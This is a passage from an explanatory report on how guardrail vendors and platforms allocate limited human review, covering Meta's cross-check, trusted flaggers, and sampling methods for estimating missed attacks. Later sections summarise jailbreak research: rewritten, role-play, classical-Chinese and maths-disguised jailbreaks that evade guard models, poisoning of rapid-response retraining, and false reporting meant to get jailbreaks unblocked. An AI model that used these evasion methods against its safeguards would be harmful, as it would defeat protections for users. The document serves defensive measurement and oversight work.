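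#### Choosing by account or by post

In 2021 Meta added a second form of cross-check that also weighted review by impact but could cover anyone's posts, not just those by famous people. An algorithm ranks posts that Meta is about to act against, using the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the planned enforcement, the probability that the decision is wrong, the post's predicted reach, and the sensitivity of the account.

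The second form often found mistakes at a higher rate. Reviewers overturned about 80% of the decisions they checked in early 2022 and about 70% between March and May. For posts from listed accounts, the overturn rate ranged from 30% to 90%, depending on the period. This rate is close to what this report calls review efficiency, except that it counts every reversal as a correction, even when the second reviewer was wrong.

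Meta nevertheless guaranteed review only to the listed accounts. Its regional teams reviewed posts from those accounts first, then used any remaining time to review posts the algorithm had picked. If no one reviewed a post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta carried out its original decision. The Oversight Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of posts in this way.

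When the overturn rate for listed accounts was 30%, moving 100 reviews from these accounts to the algorithm's queue could have prevented about 40 to 50 more wrongful removals, if the overturn rate in that queue had stayed at 70% to 80%. The gain might have been smaller, because the posts still waiting there would have ranked below the ones reviewers had already chosen. When the overturn rate for listed accounts was 90%, the move would have prevented fewer wrongful removals than leaving the reviews where they were.

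These figures support ranking by the likely impact of an error more than they support fixed lists, but they don't show how accurate either method was. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones, so nobody outside the company could tell how many reversals were right.

#### What Meta changed

Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. It committed to separating accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons where possible, but warned that the distinction isn't always clear. It also promised to look for ways to limit harm while a post awaits review, and said it already removed some extremely severe content in the meantime.

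By mid-2023 Meta had cleared its backlog of posts from listed accounts. For nine in ten jobs opened between January and June of that year, resolution times were 96% shorter than in the previous six months, enough to cut a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure comes from Meta and may leave out the slowest tenth of jobs.

Meta rejected proposals to let users apply for the lists and to publicly label the politicians, businesses and media accounts on them. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts received while awaiting extra review, which would be the best measure of the programme's harm to other users.

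In 2025 the teams running cross-check asked the Oversight Board how to cover more users. This led Meta to invest further in a system called Dynamic Multi Review, according to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). It sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how many people have seen the post and how much harm it could do.

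#### Would extra review be unfair to a guardrail's other customers?

Cross-check delays the removal of harmful posts from listed accounts, so strangers suffer much of the harm from this extra care. A guardrail blocks a request first and a reviewer can check it later, so extra review for a large customer doesn't expose anyone to a harmful answer unless the vendor also stops blocking that customer's requests.

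Smaller customers still lose out because reviewers have less time for them. The pharmacy chain could wait weeks for a correction that a bigger company gets in an hour. A vendor can reasonably sell faster support, but it shouldn't assume that corrections from the customers who buy it are representative of the guardrail's mistakes. The Oversight Board accepted that Meta could protect business partners, and recommended either handling them separately or ranking them below people whose expression matters for human rights. A vendor could similarly set aside a fixed number of reviews for contract commitments and assign the rest according to how much harm the mistakes do.

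### Trusted flaggers and false reports

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also requires platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content that "trusted flaggers" submit within their area of expertise, and to decide on them without undue delay. The platform still has to judge whether the content is illegal.

National regulators award trusted flagger status. According to *Trusted flaggers*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must show that they are experts in finding illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and submit notices diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) are meant to help platforms and regulators apply the rules on trusted flaggers. The German digital industry association BVDW supports the system if the rules are proportionate,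 and warns in its *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026) against practices that differ between countries.

Trusted flaggers mostly help a platform find content it has missed, while cross-check is meant to prevent wrongful removals. Both put ordinary users further back in the queue. The trusted flaggers' advantage is easier to defend because it depends on the quality of their reports. If 80 out of 100 notices from an expert group are correct, compared with 10 out of 100 from the general public, reviewing the expert notices first will find eight times as many violations for the same effort.

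This priority can still distort what a platform notices, because a harm that several expert groups monitor will get much faster attention than one that no group has taken up. Government bodies can also apply for trusted flagger status, and the first awards led to a public debate about how much power trusted flaggers should have.

Any system that ranks items by complaints is vulnerable to coordinated false reporting. If each report raises a post's priority, a group with a thousand accounts can push a harmless post to the front of the queue, where a hurried reviewer might remove it. Meta gave the risk of false reports as one reason for not identifying the accounts on its lists. It also feared that a public label would attract attackers and might encourage some account owners to post harmful content.

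One defence is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports were correct. That isn't enough on its own, because new accounts have no record. If a new account's report counts for a tenth as much as a trusted reporter's, a thousand new accounts still count as much as a hundred trusted reporters. The platform should also group reports about the same post, so that one careful review settles them all. Vetted flaggers are harder to imitate than ordinary accounts, but a vetted organisation that became careless or partisan could do more damage with each report than an ordinary account could.

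Guardrail vendors have to consider false reports from their own customers. Someone who wants a jailbreak to work could report every block as a mistake, hoping that a reviewer, or a classifier retrained on the reports, would start letting it through.

A large customer can also exploit weights that favour small customers by splitting its traffic among many accounts. Suppose the customer with 10,000 detections uses 100 accounts, with 100 detections each. Under square-root weights, each account has a weight of 10, so the accounts total 1,000, while the two genuine small customers total 20. The large customer again gets 98% of the reviews. Equal weights produce the same result. A vendor should therefore apply the weights to the organisation that signed the contract, which is easy with business customers and much harder with free accounts.

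### Privacy limits on human review

Customer weights are useful only if people are allowed to read the customer's requests. Microsoft's staff can read only flagged or suspicious material, and some customers are exempt even from that review. OpenAI's zero-retention option and Anthropic's planned scheme for businesses prevent the vendor's staff from reading requests.

These arrangements can remove the most important customers from the sample. If the customer with 10,000 detections has a zero-retention contract, the vendor can review at most the 200 detections from the other two, or 2% of the total. Hospitals and banks are especially likely to want such terms, and their requests may be very different from everyone else's. Reviewing more requests from other customers won't make up for the missing ones.

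The vendor then depends on the customer to report mistakes. It could ask the customer's staff to check a sample of blocked requests and send back their verdicts without the text. Those reviewers would naturally apply their own company's policy, so the vendor would need to explain its general policy and ask for a separate verdict under it. The vendor would also rely on the customer to be honest about misuse by its own employees.

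Consumer chatbots have different rules, and people may read conversations that no safety system has flagged. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Project Lily is separate from safety review. Its contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to improve their quality, partly by making the chatbot less sycophantic.

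The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot and where they may live. Anthropic also has people review conversations to improve its models if the user has turned on a setting that allows this, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

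When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Constantin argues that this matters under EU law, because the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On that reading, a company must tell users about contractors who see their conversations, even if it removes names first.

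Removing identifying details also makes it harder to apply a customer's own policy. A contractor who sees an anonymous question about malware can judge whether the answer was clear, but can't tell whether the question came from a security firm or a school. To judge whether the request was safe, the contractor would need to see the customer's policy, even if the vendor hid the customer's name.

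## The case for a sample with known probabilities

The main reason to draw some reviews at random is to estimate how much the other reviews miss. A vendor that reviews only flags, complaints and unusual requests can miss problems anywhere in its traffic, and it usually doesn't know how many. When a contract stops a vendor from reading a customer's requests, the vendor at least knows which requests it hasn't checked.

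Suppose the company with the hypothetical guardrail reviews only requests that score 0.3 or higher. It will conclude that there are 1,400 attacks a day and that the guardrail blocks 950 of them, a recall of 68%. The true recall is 59%, because another 200 attacks a day score below 0.3. Reviewing more requests that score 0.3 or higher would make the company's estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If a new attack family then added 1,000 attacks a day that all scored 0.02, the true recall would fall to 37%, and the company would still measure 68%.

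### Weighting reviews by inclusion probability

The company doesn't have to review every request with the same probability. It can review some kinds much more often than others, as long as it knows how much more often and corrects for it afterwards. The correction divides each attack that reviewers find by its inclusion probability, the known chance that the draw would pick that request:

estimated attacks = sum over the attacks found of (1 ÷ inclusion probability)

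A request with a one in five chance of review counts as five requests. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Here is what happens if the company splits its 500 daily reviews into 200 from the high band, 200 from the middle band and 100 from the low band, and draws at random within each:

| Score | Requests a day | Reviews | Each review stands for | Attacks found on average | Estimated attacks on average |
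|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and above | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 190 | 950 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| Below 0.3 | 998,000 | 100 | 9,980 | 0.02 | 200 |

The estimate is correct on average, at 1,600 attacks, but it varies widely from day to day. On about 98% of days, reviewers find no attack in the low band, and the estimate is about 1,400. Roughly once in 50 days they find one, which adds 9,980 attacks to the estimate and cuts the estimated recall to about 8%.

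Every request needs an inclusion probability above zero, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of request that reviewers never see. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, points out that if low-risk items never reach a reviewer, it may be impossible to recover the true rate without strong assumptions.

### What it means to find nothing

On most days the 100 low-scoring requests will all be harmless, which sounds reassuring but rules out very little. If a share p of the low band were attacks, the chance that n random reviews found none would be

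(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this p is close to 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 100 clean reviews, the attack rate in the low band could still be as high as 3%. That would be about 30,000 attacks a day, and the guardrail's recall would be 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 attacks a day, takes about 3,000 clean reviews and would mean a recall of at least 40%. At 100 reviews a day this takes a month, and the result describes the month as a whole, so an attack family that appeared in the last week would hardly affect it.

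There is also about a 45% chance, at the true rate of 0.02%, that the 3,000 reviews include at least one attack. If they include exactly one, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%.

### Measuring recall for a regulator

The Digital Services Act requires platforms in the EU to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that plain accuracy would let platforms report almost nothing useful, because it stays high whenever violations are rare.

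Researchers built a deliberately crude filter to show that a filter can have high accuracy and still perform poorly. It removed any comment containing one of ten keywords from a set of 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only about a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless.

Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report precision and recall instead, and they connect both to rights in EU law. Precision indicates how well a platform respects freedom of expression, because each wrongful removal interferes with it. They connect recall to the right to non-discrimination, since a violation that stays up may be discriminatory content that the platform failed to act on. When they wrote, a preparatory document for the EU's reporting template called for only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate".

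Precision is fairly cheap to estimate, because reviewers only need to check a random sample of the removals. For recall, they have to find violations among everything the platform left up. If p is the share of violations there, the number of randomly chosen labels needed to estimate p to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is about

n = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

This gives 1,532 labels when 5.9% of items are violations, about 9,500 at 1%, and about 96,000 at 0.1%. It gives about 480,000 for the low band of the hypothetical guardrail, which would take its reviewers more than two and a half years to complete.

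#### Stratified sampling

Wei and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by using stratified sampling, as does the 200/200/100 split above. A classifier scores all the content, the content is sorted into bins by score, and people label a random sample from each bin. The overall estimate is the average of the bins' violation rates, weighted by bin size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide which items are violations.

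The best number of labels for a bin is proportional to

bin size × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is now the violation rate in that bin. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in each bin and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. In their simulation with the news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, and the worst versions saved nothing.

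For the hypothetical guardrail, the formula allocates 7 reviews to the high band, 17 to the middle band and 476 to the low band. The low band gets most of the reviews because it is so large that even a small uncertainty about its attack rate adds more error to the estimate than the other two bands do. With this allocation, the typical error (one standard deviation) in the daily estimate of attacks is about 660, compared with about 1,400 for the 200/200/100 split.

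#### Six communities on Reddit

Wei and colleagues tested recall reporting by estimating how many personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They sorted each community's comments into eight bins of equal size and labelled 50 from each bin.

| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
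| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% |

These recall figures are upper estimates because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. That assumption is least plausible for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. The data also didn't show whether software or a person removed a comment, but the reporting duty covers only automated tools.

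The confidence intervals published by Wei and colleagues look too narrow. They calculate that estimating the rate for r/politics to within 20% would take 1,033 labels. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 400 labels should give a margin of about 32%, but their published interval is only about 8% either way. The figure for r/legaladvice is based on six personal attacks. Wider intervals would still show a large gap between r/politics and r/legaladvice in the rate of visible attacks, but they might not support the ranking of the communities in between.

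### Pinterest's daily measurements

The idea of using a classifier's scores to make random samples more informative dates back to at least 2017, when Facebook applied for the patent *Evaluating Content for Compliance with a Content Policy* (Strauss, 2021). The patent describes sampling content for quality review with weights based on risk scores and view counts. The most detailed recent account of such a system is *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). It covers a system that had run every day for over a year at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, estimating the share of each day's views that went to posts breaking a given policy.

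Each post that someone viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the post's number of views and s is its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. A post with twice the views, or about twice the risk score, is then twice as likely to enter the sample. The small constant ε keeps every weight above zero. New posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median, so they can also be drawn.

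The software has to sample from tens of millions of posts without holding them all in memory. As each post arrives, the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U) ÷ w, where w is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest results. Posts with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept, but any post can get into the sample.

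Once the sampled posts have labels, the estimator removes the effect of the uneven draw:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ (C ÷ p)

Here Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, p is a post's weight divided by the total of all weights, and the sums run over the sampled posts. With both exponents at 1, the view counts cancel, so each post counts in proportion to 1 ÷ s.

Suppose a sample of 100 posts contains 90 with a risk score of 0.5, of which nine are violations, and ten with a score of 0.05, all harmless. The raw violation rate is 9%, but the sample has too many risky posts. Weighting each post by 1 ÷ its score corrects for this and lowers the estimate to 4.7% (18 ÷ 380). If one of the ten low-scoring posts had been a violation, the estimate would have been 10%.

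Each post's weight in the estimate is C ÷ p, and uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Pinterest tracks this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is about 33, so the 100 labels give roughly the same precision as 33 equally weighted ones.

#### Results from production and from simulation

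Dobi and colleagues compared this method with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels, over a year of daily runs. The table combines that comparison with the label budgets they give as representative:

| Policy area | Share of violations in the sample, compared with sampling by views alone | Labels a day | Smallest change the system can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times as high | 50,000 | 6.0% |
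| B | 11.4 times as high | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times as high | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The detectable changes are relative, so if prevalence in area C were 1%, the system could detect a move to 1.05%. These figures apply to weekly averages and to a test that would catch a real change of that size 80% of the time. The formula assumes that one day's errors are independent of the next day's, so Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case and check it against past data. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't verify the estimates.

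The tests of how the method can fail are simulations. In a simulated population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. When γ was raised to 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few low-scoring items carried nearly all the weight in the estimate. A company that relies too heavily on its classifier's scores when sampling can therefore find many more violations but get a less precise estimate.

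Another simulation made the risk scores less accurate, as might happen when users and attackers change their behaviour. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became up to 63% wider. The effective sample size hardly changed despite this, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

In Pinterest's production system, prevalence estimates correlate only weakly across policies with the violations users report. This also gives some support to the claim that alarms are a poor guide to prevalence.

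#### Checking the labels

People can't produce tens of thousands of labels a day, so Pinterest has a language model label the posts, using a policy description that experts have reviewed. It uses these labels only for measurement, not enforcement. Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with labels from policy experts. After launch, it sends people a random subsample of the posts every day.

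In tests against the experts' labels, a majority vote of three language model labels had an F1 score 1.8 percentage points below a single trained reviewer's in one policy area and 0.6 points below it in another. A majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer in the same two areas. In the first area, the individual language models' recall varied widely, from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it.

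When violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error in prevalence. If the labeller catches a share r of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless posts, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is only 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%. The same labeller would do even worse in the hypothetical guardrail's low band, where it would report about 1,180 attacks a day, only 180 of them real.

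If the company knows r and f, it can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

But the corrected estimate is reliable only if f is known very precisely. In the low band, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f would shift the corrected estimate by about 110 attacks, more than half of the true number. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and switches to the corrected one when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

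Pinterest sends people a subsample from the same random draw as its main sample, so the labeller's error rates measured on it apply to the posts that users see. A test set of difficult examples would overstate those rates, because a labeller will make far more mistakes on borderline posts than on ordinary ones.

Human reviewers also mark harmless items as attacks, and a single such mistake in the low band could add thousands of attacks to the estimate. For a guardrail with only 500 reviews a day, having a second person check every attack found in that band would take little time, since there would rarely be one. Pinterest does a similar check when a metric moves suddenly, labeling the same posts again and sending the violations that most affected the estimate to experts.

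### Combining reviews with the model's predictions

Pinterest uses risk scores to choose posts but ignores them when it calculates prevalence. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions for both. Their method starts with the model's prediction for every item, then uses the reviewed items to correct the total for the model's mistakes:

estimated rate = average over all items of [prediction + (label − prediction) ÷ inclusion probability]

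The second term is zero for items that nobody reviewed. For the hypothetical guardrail, the prediction could be 1 for a blocked request and 0 for an allowed one, so the calculation starts from 1,000 attacks a day. Each wrongful block that reviewers find lowers the total, and each missed attack they find raises it. On average, these corrections subtract 50 and add 650, which gives the true figure of 1,600.

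The method is called active because it concentrates reviews on items where the model is unsure, as uncertainty sampling does. Unlike uncertainty sampling, it gives every item some chance of being drawn, and the weights correct for the uneven selection. With a large enough sample, the confidence intervals are valid even if the model is bad, although a bad model makes them wider.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on data that already had labels. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 US election, the method needed over 85% fewer survey answers than the standard approach without a model, and about 25% fewer than an approach that used the same predictions but chose people uniformly at random. For a question about age and income in census data, it needed around 80% fewer labels than the first approach and over 60% fewer than the second.

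A guardrail would probably save much less. Zrnic and Candès show that an estimate is most precise when each item's chance of review is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For a yes-or-no prediction, that is the square root of the chance that the prediction is wrong. If the requests within each band were all alike, this rule would assign about 470 of the 500 reviews to the low band, and the estimate would typically be off by about 670 attacks a day. That is no better than ordinary stratified sampling, because predicting "no attack" for all 998,000 low-scoring requests doesn't help identify which 200 are attacks.

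For questions with two possible answers, their experiments use a simpler measure of uncertainty, twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. With calibrated scores, this gives each band a share of the reviews equal to its share of the errors, so the low band would get only about 143 reviews. The two measures give similar results in an election survey, where most people's answers are moderately uncertain, but they differ much more when the chance of an error is 0.02%.

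An overconfident model causes a worse problem. If the classifier scores a new kind of attack as almost certainly harmless, those requests will have a tiny chance of review, and any that is reviewed will add a huge number to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. If the company drew half of its 500 reviews uniformly, every request would have at least a one in 4,000 chance of review, so no reviewed request would count for more than 4,000 requests in the estimate.

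Later work has focused on this weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives an example in which active sampling did worse than uniform sampling because the model had little training data. Its method estimates how reliable the uncertainty scores are and samples more uniformly when they are unreliable. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes a method that learns the sampling rule from data instead.

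The published tests use surveys, census records, proteins and medical images. Li and colleagues also include texts that language models scored for attributes such as political bias, which is the closest of these to moderation. Pinterest uses a related method to test product changes. It uses a labelled random sample to learn how risk scores translate into violation rates, then applies the result to a much larger set of unlabelled views.

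### Does measurement take too much time from prevention?

All of these methods use review time that could have gone to correcting mistakes. Here is what the hypothetical company would get from 500 reviews a day under four ways of drawing them:

| Reviews drawn | Wrong decisions found a day | Typical error in the daily estimate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the middle band | 225 | No valid estimate |
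| 200 high, 200 middle, 100 low | 100 | 1,400 |
| 7 high, 17 middle, 476 low | 8 | 660 |
| 500 from all requests with equal probability | 0.35 | 1,800 |

The split that measures attacks best finds 217 fewer mistakes a day than borderline review does, and its estimate is still too rough to use from one day to the next. Missing those mistakes could do real harm on a social platform, where people keep seeing a post until someone removes it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) finds that classifiers aren't good enough to moderate hate speech on Twitter without human reviewers, but that they rank tweets well enough to direct scarce reviewer time. In its simulation, existing staff were too few to reduce people's exposure to hate speech much overall, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated. Moving reviewers from the highest-ranked tweets to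 random ones would leave more hate speech up.

Random samples are also bad at finding new attacks. The novelty filter in the earlier example found about eight of the 100 daily attacks from a new family, while 476 random reviews of the low band would find one about every three weeks.

Both objections are strong against a company that spends most of its reviews on a uniform sample, but a company can also use prioritised reviews for measurement if it chooses them partly at random and records the probabilities. For the novelty filter, the company drew 500 of the 5,000 flagged requests at random, so each request had a 10% chance of being reviewed. Reviewers found eight attacks, which gives an estimate of 80 among the 5,000, and that is the true number. The company still needs to review some of the other 993,000 low-scoring requests.

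A strict ranking doesn't allow this. If reviewers take the 500 most harmful-looking items, those items have an inclusion probability of 1 and all the others have 0. Pinterest's sampling method would solve the problem with a small change to the queue. If the weights were estimates of harm, reviewers would nearly always see the items with the highest estimates, and the rest would keep a small, known chance of review.

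Complaints need different handling because nobody knows the chance that a customer will complain. A company that reviews every complaint can count each confirmed mistake once and use the random sample only to estimate mistakes among requests that nobody complained about.

The recorded probabilities also have to match which items reviewers read. If difficult items time out before anyone reads them, as happened to some posts in Meta's cross-check queue, the items reviewers read are easier than the ones the software drew. The company should save each probability at the time of the draw, because an updated classifier will give the same request a different score.

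## Dividing a fixed review budget between known and new attacks

A company that records its selection probabilities still has to decide how many of its 500 daily reviews go to each kind of detection. The five rules lead to different splits, mostly because of three factual questions: whether new attacks score near the threshold, how fast attacks change, and how much a company gains from one early example.

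If new attacks mostly score 0.5 or 0.6, borderline review will find them without a separate search, but it will never find attacks that score 0.02. If attacks change slowly, people who review new-looking requests will find nothing on most days. If one example is enough to block a whole attack family, finding the first is far more useful than finding the hundredth. A random sample is useful in all these cases because it is one way to learn which of them apply. Customer impact matters less when dividing the budget because a company can use it to rank items within any review stream.

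### Do new attacks score near the threshold?

Many new attacks probably don't score near the threshold. *AdaptiveGuard* reports a small test in which the guard model LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When the researchers rewrote the same prompts with three jailbreak methods, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. They didn't report the missed prompts' scores, but guard models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so many of the misses probably scored far below the threshold.

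A new technique can also push scores up. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. The version in use at the end of March 2026 caught 97% of a new kind of role-play jailbreak, but blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, which it had not learned to treat as harmful, and wrongly blocked 18% of the harmless requests in that test. A jump in wrongful blocks may therefore be the first sign of a new technique, which is a reason to keep a few reviews for the highest scores.

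### How fast do attacks change?

Piet and colleagues found that a detector nobody updated went from missing 0.2% of 2023 jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months. Sangfor faced much faster change and had to update its guardrail for 15 new threats in about two months of 2026, or roughly one every four days.

These figures measure different things. Piet and colleagues used jailbreaks that people had posted online, many of them built on the same few exploits. Ming and colleagues count every threat that got past the guardrail and that Sangfor decided to address, including new kinds of harm, such as the gambling requests that a bank complained about in its traffic. Some of the 15 threats were therefore new to Sangfor's policy but did not use new techniques.

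Sangfor's staff learned about new jailbreaks from customers, internal red teams, research papers and security forums, and about new kinds of harm mainly from customers. So they didn't depend on reviewing strange-looking traffic to find these threats, though Sangfor does run a novelty filter. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 threats the filter found.

### What is one early example worth?

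*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence improves after it is given a few examples of a jailbreak. The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked the input. For each example, another model wrote variants aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the examples, the variants and a set of harmless queries.

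With one example of each strategy, the share of new attempts that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy to imitate attackers who adapt. For instance, if the original strategy hid requests in one code, the altered version used another. The success rate of the altered versions fell by a factor of more than 15. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries.

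Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. About 12% of attempts succeeded across familiar and altered attacks together when the researchers retrained the classifier on copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote text-matching rules from the examples, also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

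This is strong evidence for searching for first examples, under some conditions that Peng and colleagues describe. Someone has to notice the jailbreak after it succeeds and update the classifier before many others use it. The approach also suits harms that take many successful attempts, because if one answer could help someone cause a disaster, it is too late to learn from that answer.

Later work in production supports the general claim but is less encouraging about starting from a single example. Sangfor's system starts from at least 30 examples and a written description of the threat, generates about 4,000 training items and keeps 50% to 70% of them. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system handled 14 of 15 threats without further help. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because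 the models that generate examples perform poorly in such languages.

The table gives the guardrail's F1 scores on six of the threats, in the order it learned them:

| New threat | In March 2026 | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73% | 73% | 97% |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22% | 25% | 99% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61% | 70% | 99% |
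| Help with gambling | 52% | 60% | 99% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84% | 87% | 98% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58% | 69% | 97% |

Training the guardrail on one threat helped only a little with the next. The score on requests disguised as mathematics rose by 11 points over five updates aimed at other threats, then by another 28 after an update aimed at those requests. A company therefore can't count on labels for known attacks to cover new ones. These results come from a vendor testing its own product, though the updated guardrail also did well on three sets of attacks that the team reproduced from published research.

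*AdaptiveGuard* reports similarly quick results. Its guardrail needed a median of two small updates to reach its best performance on a new attack, although some attacks took up to 38.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can manipulate the automatic learning step in the rapid-response method, which, according to the paper, Anthropic uses in its ASL-3 safeguards. Partly to prevent such manipulation, Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat before its system learns from it.

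### OpenAI's three streams

The best-documented example of combining several selection rules is the pipeline OpenAI used in 2022 to train its moderation classifier. Markov and colleagues chose production data for labelling partly at random, partly from the items with high scores, and partly from those with scores closest to 0.5. The random sample kept some of the training data similar to ordinary traffic, and the high-scoring items supplied likely violations.

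The team then pooled the selected items and reweighted them by metadata to make the selection more varied. The reweighting used the same square-root rule that can divide reviews among customers.

The team tested this three-stream selection against random sampling. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the researchers trained a model, used it to score 500,000 production samples, picked about 2,000 for labelling, and added those to the training set. About 40% of the items from the three-stream selection broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

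| Category | Share of random sample | Share of three-stream selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

Over three rounds, that comes to about 40 examples of threatening hate instead of two. The classifier also improved more in every category than with random selection.

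The experiment is good evidence that a mix beats random sampling for training on rare violations. It doesn't show how large each stream should be, because the researchers compared only the whole mix with random sampling and didn't test it with each stream removed in turn. They also didn't test choosing items for variety, citing limited computing power. They counted violations by category, so 800 violations in a round could have been 800 different attacks or 800 versions of one.

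Some rare subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds, so the team had a language model write more. Staff found other weaknesses only by deliberately attacking the moderation model. For instance, it gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

### Malware and fraudulent ads

Security teams faced the same allocation problem earlier. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied how much a few expert reviews a day could improve a malware detector. They used 1.1 million files submitted to the scanning site VirusTotal over two and a half years, and retrained the detector every week.

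| Reviews a day | Malware detected, at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 80 | 89% |

The first ten reviews added about half a percentage point each, and the next 70 added about 0.17 points each, so even a few reviews can help. But the dataset averaged only about 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews a day covered nearly 7% of them, while the hypothetical guardrail can review only 0.05% of its requests. Miller and colleagues also warn that a larger pool of training data may need more reviews for the same benefit.

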